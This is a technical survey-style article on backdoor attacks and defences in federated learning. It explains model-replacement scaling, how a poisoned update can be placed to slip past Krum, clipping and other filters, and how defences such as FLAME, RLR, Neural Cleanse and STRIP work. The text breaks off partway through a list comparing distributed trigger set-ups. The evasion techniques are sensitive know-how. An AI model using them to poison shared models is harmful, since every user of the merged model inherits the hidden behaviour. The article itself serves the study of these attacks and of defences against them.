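# Backdoor attacks in federated learning: from fixed triggers to conditional generators and latent codes

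## How can one participant plant a backdoor in a model that many train?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The server merges these changes into one shared model and sends it out again. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and had phones as its intended use. A phone keyboard could learn to predict the next word from what people type, including passwords and private messages, without uploading the text. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes growing adoption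 in healthcare and finance.

The same arrangement lets every client influence the shared model's weights. A dishonest client can train its copy to misbehave on inputs that contain a chosen change, called the trigger, and to behave normally on all others. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. If it survives when the copies are merged, everyone who uses the shared model gets it.

### One round of training

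At the start of each round, the server sends the current global model to a random sample of clients. Image experiments in this literature typically sample 10 of 100 clients. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) used those numbers with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite that reruns published attacks and defences under one set-up, uses the same numbers.

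Each sampled client trains the model for a few passes over its own data and returns its update, the difference between the weights it ends with and the weights it received. The server then averages. In the original rule, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, clients with more data count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client $k$ trained in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of its training examples, and $n$ is the total over the sampled clients $S_t$. Papers on backdoors often drop the data-size weights. A malicious client could claim an enormous dataset to gain influence, which is why Dao and colleagues count every client equally. With $m$ clients in the round, and $\Delta_k$ for client $k$'s update, the rule becomes

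$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k$$

Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a useful model if both started training from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers from different random starting points, and the average did worse than either. When both started from the same weights and each trained on its own 600 images, the average did better than both. Averaging works in FedAvg because every client in a round, including an attacker, starts from the same global model.

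Clients hold different amounts and kinds of data. Some people type far more than others, for example, and no one person's typing resembles everybody's. Researchers call such data non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution. Experimenters imitate this by splitting each class of images among clients in random, unequal shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, so one client may end up with mostly ships and another with hardly any. A single parameter controls the split, and lower values make the shares more unequal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9, and Dao and colleagues used 0.5.

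Updates from honest clients therefore differ. The client with the ships pushes the weights toward telling ships apart, a direction few other clients share that round, and the server has no single honest update to compare the rest against. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server has to tolerate this variation by design, because learning from unusual users is the reason for federating. Because honest updates vary in this way, a backdoored update can go unnoticed among them.

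### What the server can see

In basic federated learning, the server receives each client's full update and can identify who sent it. It has no access to the client's data or training process, so it cannot check that the client followed the procedure.

Even a client's update reveals some of its data. In a next-word model, some weights change only if the user typed a particular word, so anyone who reads the update can list those words. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that hides individual updates but still gives the server their sum. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose client A holds the number 3, client B holds 5, and their mask is 40. A sends 43, B sends −35, and the server adds them to get the correct total, 8, without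 learning either original number. The real protocol does this for every weight and every pair of clients. It works modulo a fixed number, so that each masked value looks uniformly random, and it can still recover the sum if up to a third of the clients drop out midway.

Secure aggregation protects users from a server that tries to see their individual updates. Bonawitz and colleagues assume in every threat model they consider that users follow the protocol. But it hides a poisoned update as well as an honest one, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider it helpful to attackers, since the server can neither detect the unusual update nor trace it to its sender. Dao and colleagues instead assume that the server can see every update. Any defence that inspects individual updates needs this assumption, so its test results do not carry over to a system that masks updates.

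### Backdoors, triggers and how to score them

The standard example of a trigger is a small white patch in the corner of an image. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some training images of handwritten digits, brightened a few pixels in the bottom right corner, changed the labels to the ones they wanted, and retrained the network on the originals and the altered copies. Even one bright pixel was enough. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In the worst case, the network gave the attacker's label to all but 0.09% of the marked images, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also built a street-sign detector with a backdoor and photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

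A trigger can also cover the whole image faintly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a pattern $k$ (a Hello Kitty cartoon, or random noise) into an image $x$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

People have trouble noticing the pattern when $\alpha$ is small. In a training set of about 600,000 images, 115 such images could be enough for a success rate above 80% against a face-recognition model. The attacker can use a faint blend in the training data, which someone might inspect, and a stronger one later to trigger the backdoor.

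The corner patch and the blend are fixed-pattern triggers, since the attacker applies the same pattern to every input. Later attacks use the model to compute the trigger, and papers on them usually state a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ lets each pixel change by up to 0.1 in either direction, or 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. A white patch on a dark corner exceeds any such budget because it changes a few pixels by nearly the full range. A blend changes each pixel by $\alpha(k-x)$, whose magnitude never exceeds $\alpha$, so it always stays within a budget of $\alpha$.

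Two numbers describe the result of an attack. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, which the attacker wants to leave unchanged to avoid suspicion. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, excluding inputs that already belong to that class. Including them would inflate the score. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to plant a pixel pattern with target "bird" by poisoned data alone, the attack failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the test images were birds.

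In federated learning the ASR also changes from round to round, so a single figure depends on when it is measured. Dao and colleagues report both the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack and the highest value in any round. Against one defence on CIFAR-10, the same fixed-pattern attack scored 11.3% on the first measure and 100% on the second. The defence could therefore appear to succeed or fail depending on which measure a paper reports.

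### Replacing the model

The simplest attack on a federated model is data poisoning, in which the client adds mislabelled examples containing the trigger to its own data and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, the client also alters the training procedure or the update itself. The distinction matters more in federated learning than elsewhere because averaging weakens data poisoning. The poisoned update is only one of ten in a round, the other nine move the model in other directions, and in most rounds the server does not select the malicious client.

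Bagdasaryan and colleagues got around this with a method they call model replacement. Take a round with ten equally weighted clients, and suppose that the attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$, starting from the global model $w_t$. The honest thing to send would be $X - w_t$. The attacker sends ten times that. The server divides by ten, as it always does, and gets

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\Big[\,10\,(X - w_t) + \sum_{\text{9 honest}} \Delta_k\Big] = X + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\text{9 honest}} \Delta_k$$

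Late in training, the honest updates mostly cancel one another, so the last term is small and the new global model is close to $X$. If a weight is 0.50 and the backdoor needs it to be 0.80, an unscaled change of 0.30 raises the global weight only to 0.53, because aggregation divides the change by 10. Scaling the change to 3.00 raises the weight to 0.80.

The factor is ten only because this server applies the full average. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server moved the global model only a tenth of the way toward the average in each round, so exact replacement required a factor of 100. An attacker who does not know the server's settings can raise the factor from round to round and test whether the backdoor works in the model the server returns. Factors well below the one needed for exact replacement still gave high backdoor accuracy.

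When a single malicious client was selected for just one training round, the attack raised backdoor accuracy almost immediately to 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. Data poisoning had no effect when it was also limited to one round. When the attacker could participate in multiple rounds, the attack was as effective with 1% of the clients as data poisoning was with 20%.

Most of those results concern what the paper calls semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a natural feature of the scene, such as green paint on a car that the model should call a bird. Model replacement also worked for a pixel pattern, but the attacker needed 20,000 clean images to train on, which is a lot to assume one phone would have. Without them, the model called nearly everything a bird. The attacker's clients in the semantic experiments used only 640 images, the same number as other clients.

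Model replacement has an obvious weakness, which is that an update ten times longer than the others stands out. A server can clip updates, shrinking any that exceed a set length. If the limit is the length of an honest update, and $X - w_t$ is about that long, clipping turns $10(X - w_t)$ back into $X - w_t$. The attacker keeps a tenth of the influence, the same as an honest client. Using a fixed patch and one round of scaled updates on CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.4% under plain averaging and 0.0% with clipping.

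The attacker therefore has to take part in many rounds. Dao and colleagues give the attacker 10 of the 100 clients, so the server selects one malicious client per round on average, and at least one in about two rounds out of three. Each selected malicious client trains on batches in which 20 of 64 images carry the trigger, then sends its update unscaled. After 300 rounds, the fixed patch reached an attack success rate of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging. This is much less dramatic than taking over the model in one round, but it's also much harder to detect in any single update. An attacker can make detection harder still by adding a penalty to the training loss for whatever the server's detector treats as abnormal, a technique that Bagdasaryan and colleagues named constrain-and-scale.

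### After the attack stops

Training by honest clients gradually weakens a backdoor. Their data contains no examples with the trigger, so their training doesn't maintain the link between trigger and target, and every round shifts the weights that encode it. Dao and colleagues describe the link between a fixed pattern and its target as memorised, and say it decays as the model is trained on ordinary images with their correct labels.

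How fast a backdoor fades depends partly on when it is planted. Early in training, honest updates overwrite it quickly because they are large and agree with one another, since every client is teaching the model the same basic shapes or common words. Near convergence, honest updates mostly cancel out, and a backdoor planted then can last a long time. The trigger also matters. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, green cars faded sooner than cars in front of a striped wall. They guessed, but did not test, that honest clients' photographs contain things closer to green cars. According to Dao and colleagues, a larger server step size plants the backdoor faster but also erases it faster.

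Dao and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack for which the ASR stays above 50%, and they tracked the backdoors for 300 rounds. Under plain averaging, the fixed patch lasted 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 48 on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided among clients by writer. Honest training therefore does eventually remove a fixed-patch backdoor. But a deployed federated model may keep training for as long as people use it, in which case a malicious client can wait for the server to select it again and repeat the attack.

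### What the attacker must control

The usual threat model has changed little since 2018. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker can choose the data on the compromised clients, run any training procedure there, edit the weights before sending them, and change tactics from round to round, but cannot control the server's averaging rule or the honest clients. *FAROS* (2026), a defence paper, also gives the attacker full control of local training, and assumes that most clients sampled in each round are honest. Authors differ on what the attacker knows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's detector, reasoning that security should not depend on a secret method. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the aggregation rule, and that the server is trustworthy but has no clean data of its own to test models on.

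The assumed share of malicious clients deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Ten malicious clients out of a hundred may be a realistic threat for a consortium of hospitals, but Bonawitz and colleagues had in mind about ten thousand phones per step, drawn from ten million. An attacker would need a million of those phones to keep a tenth of the influence without scaling its updates.

A patch or a blend has no effect until somebody adds it to an input, so the attacker must also be able to alter what the model receives when people use it. Many papers leave out this condition. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) states that the traditional backdoor attacker is malicious during both training and inference. (That paper studies vertical federated learning, in which the parties hold different features of the same records, and proposes an attack that needs no trigger.) The access required depends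 on the trigger. Anyone can stick a note on a road sign or put on a pair of glasses. A blend over the whole picture requires access to the digital image, which Chen and colleagues concede may not be feasible in real attacks. Semantic backdoors avoid the problem because their triggers, such as green cars, already appear in ordinary images.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that a pixel-trigger backdoor is strictly weaker than an adversarial example, which is a small change to an input computed to make an honestly trained model err. They reasoned that both attacks require changing the input, but only the backdoor also requires poisoning the model.

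## What do the standard defences look at?

To defend against backdoors, a server can examine the clients' updates, the combined model, or the inputs that model later receives. Nearly all defences designed for federated learning examine the updates. An update doesn't contain the patch or perturbation that the attacker trained with, so these defences can work only if backdoor training makes the update unusually long, turns it in an unusual direction, or leaves some other mark that the server can measure.

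The oldest of these defences come from work on Byzantine failures, in which a machine may send anything at all. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, observe that the early rules mainly aimed to stop convergence attacks, in which malicious clients try to keep the model from learning. The server can notice such an attack because accuracy falls, whereas a backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

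### Median, trimmed mean and geometric median

Suppose five clients each propose a change to one weight. Four honest clients propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a malicious one proposes 3.0. The mean is 1.46, well above the honest mean of 1.075, and a larger malicious value would raise it further. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that with any fixed weighted sum, such as the mean, a single client that knows the other updates can choose its own update to produce any result.

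The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately and takes the middle of the proposed values, here 1.1. The trimmed mean discards a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. With one value removed from each end, it gives 1.13. Both results stay the same if the attacker sends 3 million instead of 3.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assuming that honest clients form a majority and all draw their data from the same distribution. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the server to have an upper bound on the share of malicious clients, because $\beta$ must be at least that share. If the bound is too high, the server discards information from honest clients.

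They also proved a limit that applies to any rule. With $m$ clients holding $n$ examples each, and a malicious share $\alpha$, no algorithm can push the error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The first term is the attackers' contribution, and the second is ordinary sampling error, which would remain if every client were honest. Honest clients' results differ by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a malicious value within that spread looks like any other. Even the best rule therefore leaves the attackers some influence, in proportion to their share of the clients.

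RFA, short for robust federated aggregation, replaces the mean with the geometric median, which treats each client's model as one point instead of taking its weights separately. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, define it as the point $z$ that minimises the weighted sum of distances to the clients' models:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert$$

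Minimising the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary mean. Because the geometric median uses unsquared distances, a distant model has no more influence on it than a near one. In one dimension it is the ordinary median, which is again 1.1 in the example.

The server finds it by repeated averaging. In the procedure *FedSECA* (2024) describes, each step gives every model a weight of one divided by its distance from the current estimate, with a small floor to avoid division by zero. If the first estimate is the mean, 1.46, the value 1.3 is 0.16 away and gets a weight of 6.25, while 3.0 is 1.54 away and gets 0.65. The new weighted average is 1.24, and further steps bring it toward 1.1.

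The geometric median tolerates corrupted clients as long as they have less than half the total weight, and the server does not need to estimate how many there are. If a tenth of the weight is corrupted, the result is guaranteed to be at most 2.25 times as far from the ideal model as the furthest honest model is. When honest models are scattered, this bound allows the result to be far from the ideal model.

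### Krum

Krum selects one of the submitted updates instead of blending them. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can defeat the more obvious rule of choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the colluders send 21 and 6. The 21 raises the mean of all five values to exactly 6. The point at the mean always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server would choose the colluders' 6.

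Krum therefore ignores distant updates when it scores each one. With $m$ updates in the round and $f$ assumed attackers, the score of update $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $m-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server applies the update with the lowest score. In the original example, $m=5$ and $f=1$, so each update has two neighbours.

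| Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 3.0 | 2.89 + 3.61 | 6.50 |

Krum selects 1.0 and rejects 3.0. If the malicious client sends 1.05 instead, its nearest neighbours are 1.0 and 1.1, each at a squared distance of 0.0025, so its score is 0.005. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 each score 0.0125, and the other two score higher, so Krum selects the poisoned update, which has the lowest score. The median and the trimmed mean also return 1.05.

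Krum measures how close an update is to its neighbours, but not how the update changes the model's behaviour. In one dimension, a value close to the others could do little harm, but a real update covers millions of weights. A malicious client can stay close to the honest updates overall and still make the changes that its backdoor needs. If Krum then selects that update, the attacker does better than under plain averaging, because the server applies the whole update instead of the tenth it would apply when averaging ten clients.

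Multi-Krum selects several updates instead of one and averages them. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, which they call m-Krum, the server picks one update using Krum, removes it from the list, and repeats. With ten updates and one assumed attacker, their condition allows at most five picks.

Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum requires $2f+2<m$ and honest updates drawn independently from one distribution. It also requires those updates to lie fairly close to the true gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. With ten clients and one attacker, the typical distance between an honest update and the gradient must be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length. Near convergence the gradient shrinks and the condition fails, and they acknowledge that malicious clients can exploit the noise at this stage. A backdoor planted then also lasts longest, as the previous section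 described. Honest updates differ even more when clients hold unequal data, which Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list among the conditions that undermine robust aggregation in general.

The server must also supply $f$ without knowing how many clients are malicious. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore treats the estimate and the true number as separate quantities. Even an accurate count of malicious clients in the whole population does not determine how many are sampled in a given round. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10 per round, about a quarter of rounds include two or more malicious clients.

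### Clipping, noise and sign votes

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, combine norm clipping, the usual answer to model replacement, with random noise. With equal client weights and a length limit $M$, the rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_k \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert / M)} + \text{Gaussian noise}$$

The server includes every client's update without trying to identify attackers. Clipping relies on the assumption that a backdoor needs a large update, and the noise is meant to mask small changes that survive clipping. Sun and colleagues borrow both steps from differential privacy, a formal method for hiding any one person's data in a result, but they add far less noise than privacy would require. They assume that the attacker knows the clipping threshold $M$ and stays within it, and they do not say how to choose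 $M$ or the noise level.

"Weak differential privacy" refers to more than one procedure. Sun and colleagues clip each client's update before combining the updates. Dao and colleagues describe a defence that clips the weights of the combined model and then adds noise. Clipping the combined model does not limit any one client's share of it, so results for the two procedures are not interchangeable.

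The robust learning rate, or RLR, of Ozdayi and colleagues uses the signs of the updates. For each weight, every client in effect votes for an increase or a decrease. If the vote is lopsided enough, the server applies the average change as usual. If not, it applies the same change in the opposite direction. With $\eta$ for the server's usual step size and $\theta$ for the threshold, the step size for weight $i$ is

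$$\eta_i = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,i})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten clients and a threshold of 4, if seven clients increase a weight and three decrease it, the signs of their changes sum to 4 and the server applies the average change. Now suppose five honest clients increase a weight that matters only to the backdoor, four decrease it, and their changes cancel out. The attacker adds a change of 3.0, so the average is 0.3. The signs sum to only 2, which is below the threshold, so with a step size of 1 the server moves the weight by −0.3, the opposite direction from the one the attacker wanted.

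RLR works if malicious and honest clients push at least some weights in opposite directions and the number of attackers is well below $\theta$, so the server needs to know roughly how many attackers there are. If the backdoor can use a direction that honest clients also favour, the vote passes and RLR changes nothing. RLR also reverses the updates to weights on which honest clients disagree only because their data differ.

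### Filters that discard updates

An update filter decides which updates to admit before the server combines them. *FLAME* (2021) applies such a filter before clipping and adding noise. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of client models, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It clusters the models by these distances and keeps the majority cluster. Next, it measures the length of each client's update, which is the difference between the client's model and the global model. It uses the median length as the clipping limit and shortens any longer update to that limit. It then averages the clipped models and adds noise in proportion to the limit.

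The filter and the clipping each handle updates that the other can miss. An update ten times too long can pass the angle test if its direction is ordinary, but clipping then removes the extra length. The filter may also reject an update in an unusual direction that is short enough to pass the clipping step unchanged. The scheme relies on a majority of honest clients whose models cluster together, and it doesn't stop a poisoned update of ordinary length and direction. Unlike a fixed $M$, the median limit adjusts as honest updates shrink during training.

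FoolsGold, an aggregation rule that Ozdayi and colleagues compare with their own, relies on nearly the opposite pattern. It gives less weight to updates that resemble one another, assuming that malicious clients share a goal while honest clients have varied data. These assumptions can fail because there may be only one attacker, and honest clients may have similar data and so send very similar updates.

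RFLBAT also groups updates by similarity, but it first reduces them to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the updates vary most. The server then drops outliers, clusters the remaining updates, and keeps the cluster whose updates look honest by their cosine similarity. RFLBAT can therefore detect a backdoor only if the backdoor accounts for a visible part of the variation among updates. If honest clients differ from one another more than the poisoned update differs from them, the retained directions may mostly describe differences among honest clients.

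DeepSight tries to infer what kind of data a client trained on. A classifier's last layer has one output for each class, and training on many examples of a class changes the weights of that output more. If the server finds that the change is concentrated in a few outputs, the client's training data probably covered few classes, which DeepSight treats as a sign of poisoning. The server also feeds random inputs to each client's model and compares its predictions with those of the global model. It clusters the clients using these measurements and the angles between their last-layer changes, rejects any cluster with too many suspicious members, and clips the remaining updates. DeepSight is aimed at attackers whose training data is less varied than that of honest clients. However, an honest client whose images are mostly of ships also produces a concentrated change, and an attacker can make its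 own change less concentrated by mixing in many ordinary examples from all classes.

FLDetector compares each client with its own past. From the client's last update and the movement of the global model since then, the server predicts the next one:

$$\hat g_k^{\,t} = g_k^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat H^t$ estimates how the gradient changes as the weights move, and the server computes it from earlier rounds. A client's suspicion score is the distance between its predicted and actual updates, averaged over several rounds. If the scores fall into distinct groups, the server removes the clients in the higher-scoring group. Honest clients should be predictable because they keep training on the same data for the same purpose. An attacker who keeps the same poisoned examples and the same goal may be predictable too. The method also needs a history for each client, which is harder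 to build if the server samples each client only once in ten rounds on average.

In BackdoorIndicator, the server trains the global model to give chosen labels to images unlike those of the real task, such as pictures from another dataset, before sending it to the clients. Ordinary training tends to erase this behaviour, but training on a backdoor with the same target label tends to preserve it, because both teach the model to put unusual inputs into that class. When the clients return their models, the server tests them on its own unusual images and discards any model that still gives the chosen labels too often. The method depends on triggered images being unusual for the target class, so a trigger that made images resemble ordinary members of the class would weaken the effect.

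Unlike Krum and FLAME, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator run the clients' models on inputs. But these inputs are random noise or unrelated pictures, and neither method is designed to find the attacker's trigger.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that any filter or robust aggregation method that lets the model learn at all must also let through a backdoor with a small enough deviation. Deviation is the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. The poisoned update at 1.05 is the simplest case. The argument alone does not establish whether an update with such a small deviation can still carry a working backdoor, which depends on the attack.

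### Defences that look for a trigger

Trigger inversion starts from a finished model and searches for a trigger that would explain its behaviour. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, was designed for ordinary, centrally trained models. For each class $t$, it looks for a mask $\mu$, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern $p$ to put there:

$$\min_{\mu,\,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(F((1-\mu)\odot x + \mu\odot p),\ t\big) + \lambda \lVert \mu \rVert_1$$

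The sum runs over clean images $x$, and the same mask and pattern must work for all of them. $F$ is the model, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the loss $\ell$ is low when the model gives the altered image label $t$. The last term penalises large masks. The result for each class is roughly the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images to that class. The patch for a normal class has to be large, since it must overcome whatever else is in the picture. For a backdoored class, a small patch is enough, because the attacker has trained the model to respond to one. Suppose the patches for ten classes have sizes 9, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100. Their median is 82.5, and the median distance from that median is 7.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies 7.5 by 1.4826, a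 standard correction that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and divides each patch's distance from 82.5 by the result. The patch of size 9 scores 6.6. Neural Cleanse flags a class as a suspected target if its patch is smaller than the median and scores above 2.

This procedure relies on one compact trigger working for many inputs and on most classes being clean. If the attacker uses a faint pattern over the whole image, the true mask covers every pixel, so the penalty steers the search away from it. If every class is a target, there may be no outlier among the masks, even if all of them are small.

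STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends an incoming image with a number of clean ones, asks the model to classify each blend, and measures how much the answers vary. An ordinary picture of a dog mixed with a truck, a bird and a ship should produce uncertain and changing answers. A strong trigger keeps producing the target class whatever lies underneath. The measure is entropy, averaged over the blends:

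$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. With ten classes, $H$ ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 3.32 for an even spread. The server sets a threshold from the entropies of clean images and rejects any input that falls below it. STRIP therefore needs a trigger that works on almost any background and survives blending. A perturbation calculated for one particular image may have neither property.

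Only trigger inversion and input checks are fixed-pattern defences. They look for a change that works across many inputs, and Neural Cleanse looks specifically for a small one. Krum, FLAME and RLR don't look for patterns in images, so a reliance on fixed patterns can't explain any failure against generated triggers. A new kind of trigger can affect them only by changing the updates that malicious clients send, for instance if the backdoor needs smaller weight changes than a patch would. Explaining such a failure therefore requires measuring the updates.

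### Repairing the combined model

Removal defences are meant to weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger. In fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, the defender runs clean images through the model and records how strongly each neuron in a late layer responds. The defender then removes neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy begins to fall, and trains the remaining network further on clean data. The method relies on the conjecture, which Sun and colleagues also mention, that a backdoor occupies spare capacity in the network. If the backdoor uses the same neurons as the ordinary task, pruning cannot remove it without harming performance on that task.

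Fine-tuning can also work alone. The server continues to train the combined model on correctly labelled images and relies on this to overwrite the backdoor, much as honest clients do after an attack stops. Fenaux and colleagues write the result as a mixture,

$$w' = (1-\gamma)\,w + \gamma\,T(w,d)$$

where $T(w,d)$ is the model after training on the clean set $d$, and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how far the server moves toward it. The idea is that a backdoor which changed the weights only a little needs only a little retraining. One that changed them a lot needs more, and on a small dataset this risks damaging the model's ordinary accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues use a variant that starts with a high learning rate. In federated models this often made the gradients explode and ruined the weights, so they clip the gradients during fine-tuning.

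### What the server needs

The methods make different demands on the server, and some of these conflict with the usual design of a federated system.

| Defence | Individual updates | Data held by the server | Number of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Visible | None | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean | Visible | None | Upper bound on their share |
| RFA | Can stay hidden | None | Less than half the weight |
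| Krum, Multi-Krum | Visible | None | Estimate required |
| Norm clipping with noise | Lengths visible or proved | None | No estimate |
| RLR | Signs visible | None | Well below the vote threshold |
| FLAME | Visible | None | Fewer than half |
| RFLBAT | Visible | None | No estimate |
| FLDetector | Visible, with each client's history | None | No estimate |
| DeepSight | Visible, as models the server can run | Random inputs | No estimate |
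| BackdoorIndicator | Visible, as models the server can run | Images from outside the task | No estimate |
| Neural Cleanse | Not needed | Clean images | No estimate |
| STRIP | Not needed | Clean images, and access to each input in use | No estimate |
| Pruning, fine-tuning | Not needed | Clean images, with labels for fine-tuning | No estimate |

Secure aggregation rules out most of the defences that need visible updates, but RFA is designed to work with it. Pillutla and colleagues compute the geometric median through a few rounds of secure averaging, which takes about three times as much communication as usual. Each client calculates its own weight from its distance to the current estimate, so a client that lies at this step can avoid being down-weighted. Pillutla and colleagues state that clients may submit a corrupted model but must follow the aggregation procedure faithfully. Norm clipping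 could also work with hidden updates if each client supplied a range proof, which shows cryptographically that its update is short enough. Sun and colleagues describe doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

Researchers disagree about whether a defence can assume that the server has clean data. Dao and colleagues rule this out, arguing that it contradicts the privacy promise of federated learning. Fenaux and colleagues think that a server could reasonably obtain a small set from public sources, volunteers or one trusted client. They cap the set at a few per cent of the total training data, since a server with much more could train a model by itself. In their main example, it has 2,000 images, fewer than the average client holds. This seems easy to arrange for a hospital consortium, but it is harder for a phone keyboard, where the useful data is private messages.

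## How did triggers change from a fixed patch to a learned perturbation?

A fixed patch is easy to plant, but the attacker must choose its one target class before training and cannot change it afterwards. The patch is also visible. Nobody else sees the poisoned training images, which stay on the malicious client, but people may well see the image that the attacker later gives to the finished model. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *FTA* that anyone who finds a strange square in a misclassified image can tell that the error was deliberate.

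A patch is also unrelated to anything the model has learned. A model that recognises ships and dogs does not already associate a white square with either, so the malicious clients must train it to do so. According to Qiao and colleagues, the convolutional layers, which pick out shapes and textures, must learn to detect the patch, and the final layers must learn to connect it to the target class. Both changes can make a malicious update stand out from honest ones. Later training by honest clients gradually erases the association.

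How quickly a fixed trigger stops working depends on where the attacker puts it. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) poisoned a model that classifies loans using 91 features. When the trigger altered features that mattered little to the ordinary task, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 85.72% after 20 rounds. When it altered features that the model relied on, the ASR was 0%. A fixed trigger seems to last best in a part of the input that the ordinary task ignores. Learned triggers, by contrast, mostly exploit patterns that the model already responds to.

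### Dividing the patch among several clients

Before attackers learned their triggers, Xie and colleagues tried to make a fixed trigger more effective by splitting it among clients. In their distributed backdoor attack (DBA), the image trigger is four small bars near the top left corner. Each of four malicious clients adds only one bar to its poisoned images, and all four use the same target class. The attacker later uses all four bars together, although no client has trained on the whole pattern.

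They compared DBA with a single attacker who trained on the whole pattern, and kept the total number of trigger pixels nearly equal. In one test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the DBA clients took turns in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, each sending a single update scaled by a factor of 100. The lone attacker sent one such update in round 18. Fifty rounds later, DBA had an ASR of 89% and the lone attacker 21%.

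DBA also did better than the lone attacker against two defences when the attackers took part in every round. Under FoolsGold, its attack success rate on MNIST reached 91.55% by round 30, compared with 2.91% for the lone attacker. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, DBA succeeded under RFA, while the lone attacker failed for at least 80 rounds. Xie and colleagues found that the DBA updates were closer to the geometric median, so RFA gave them more weight.

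These comparisons matched the number of pixels but not the number of attackers. In the MNIST test, DBA delivered four scaled updates and the attack it was compared with delivered one. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review that also reruns DBA, examined 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared attackers using pieces of a trigger with the same attackers using the whole trigger. It also examined 15 papers that used DBA to test other attacks or defences, and none reported whether a single piece of the trigger worked alone.

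To separate the two effects, Lian and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- one malicious client that trains on the whole pattern
- four malicious clients that each train on the whole pattern
- four malicious clients that each train on one piece

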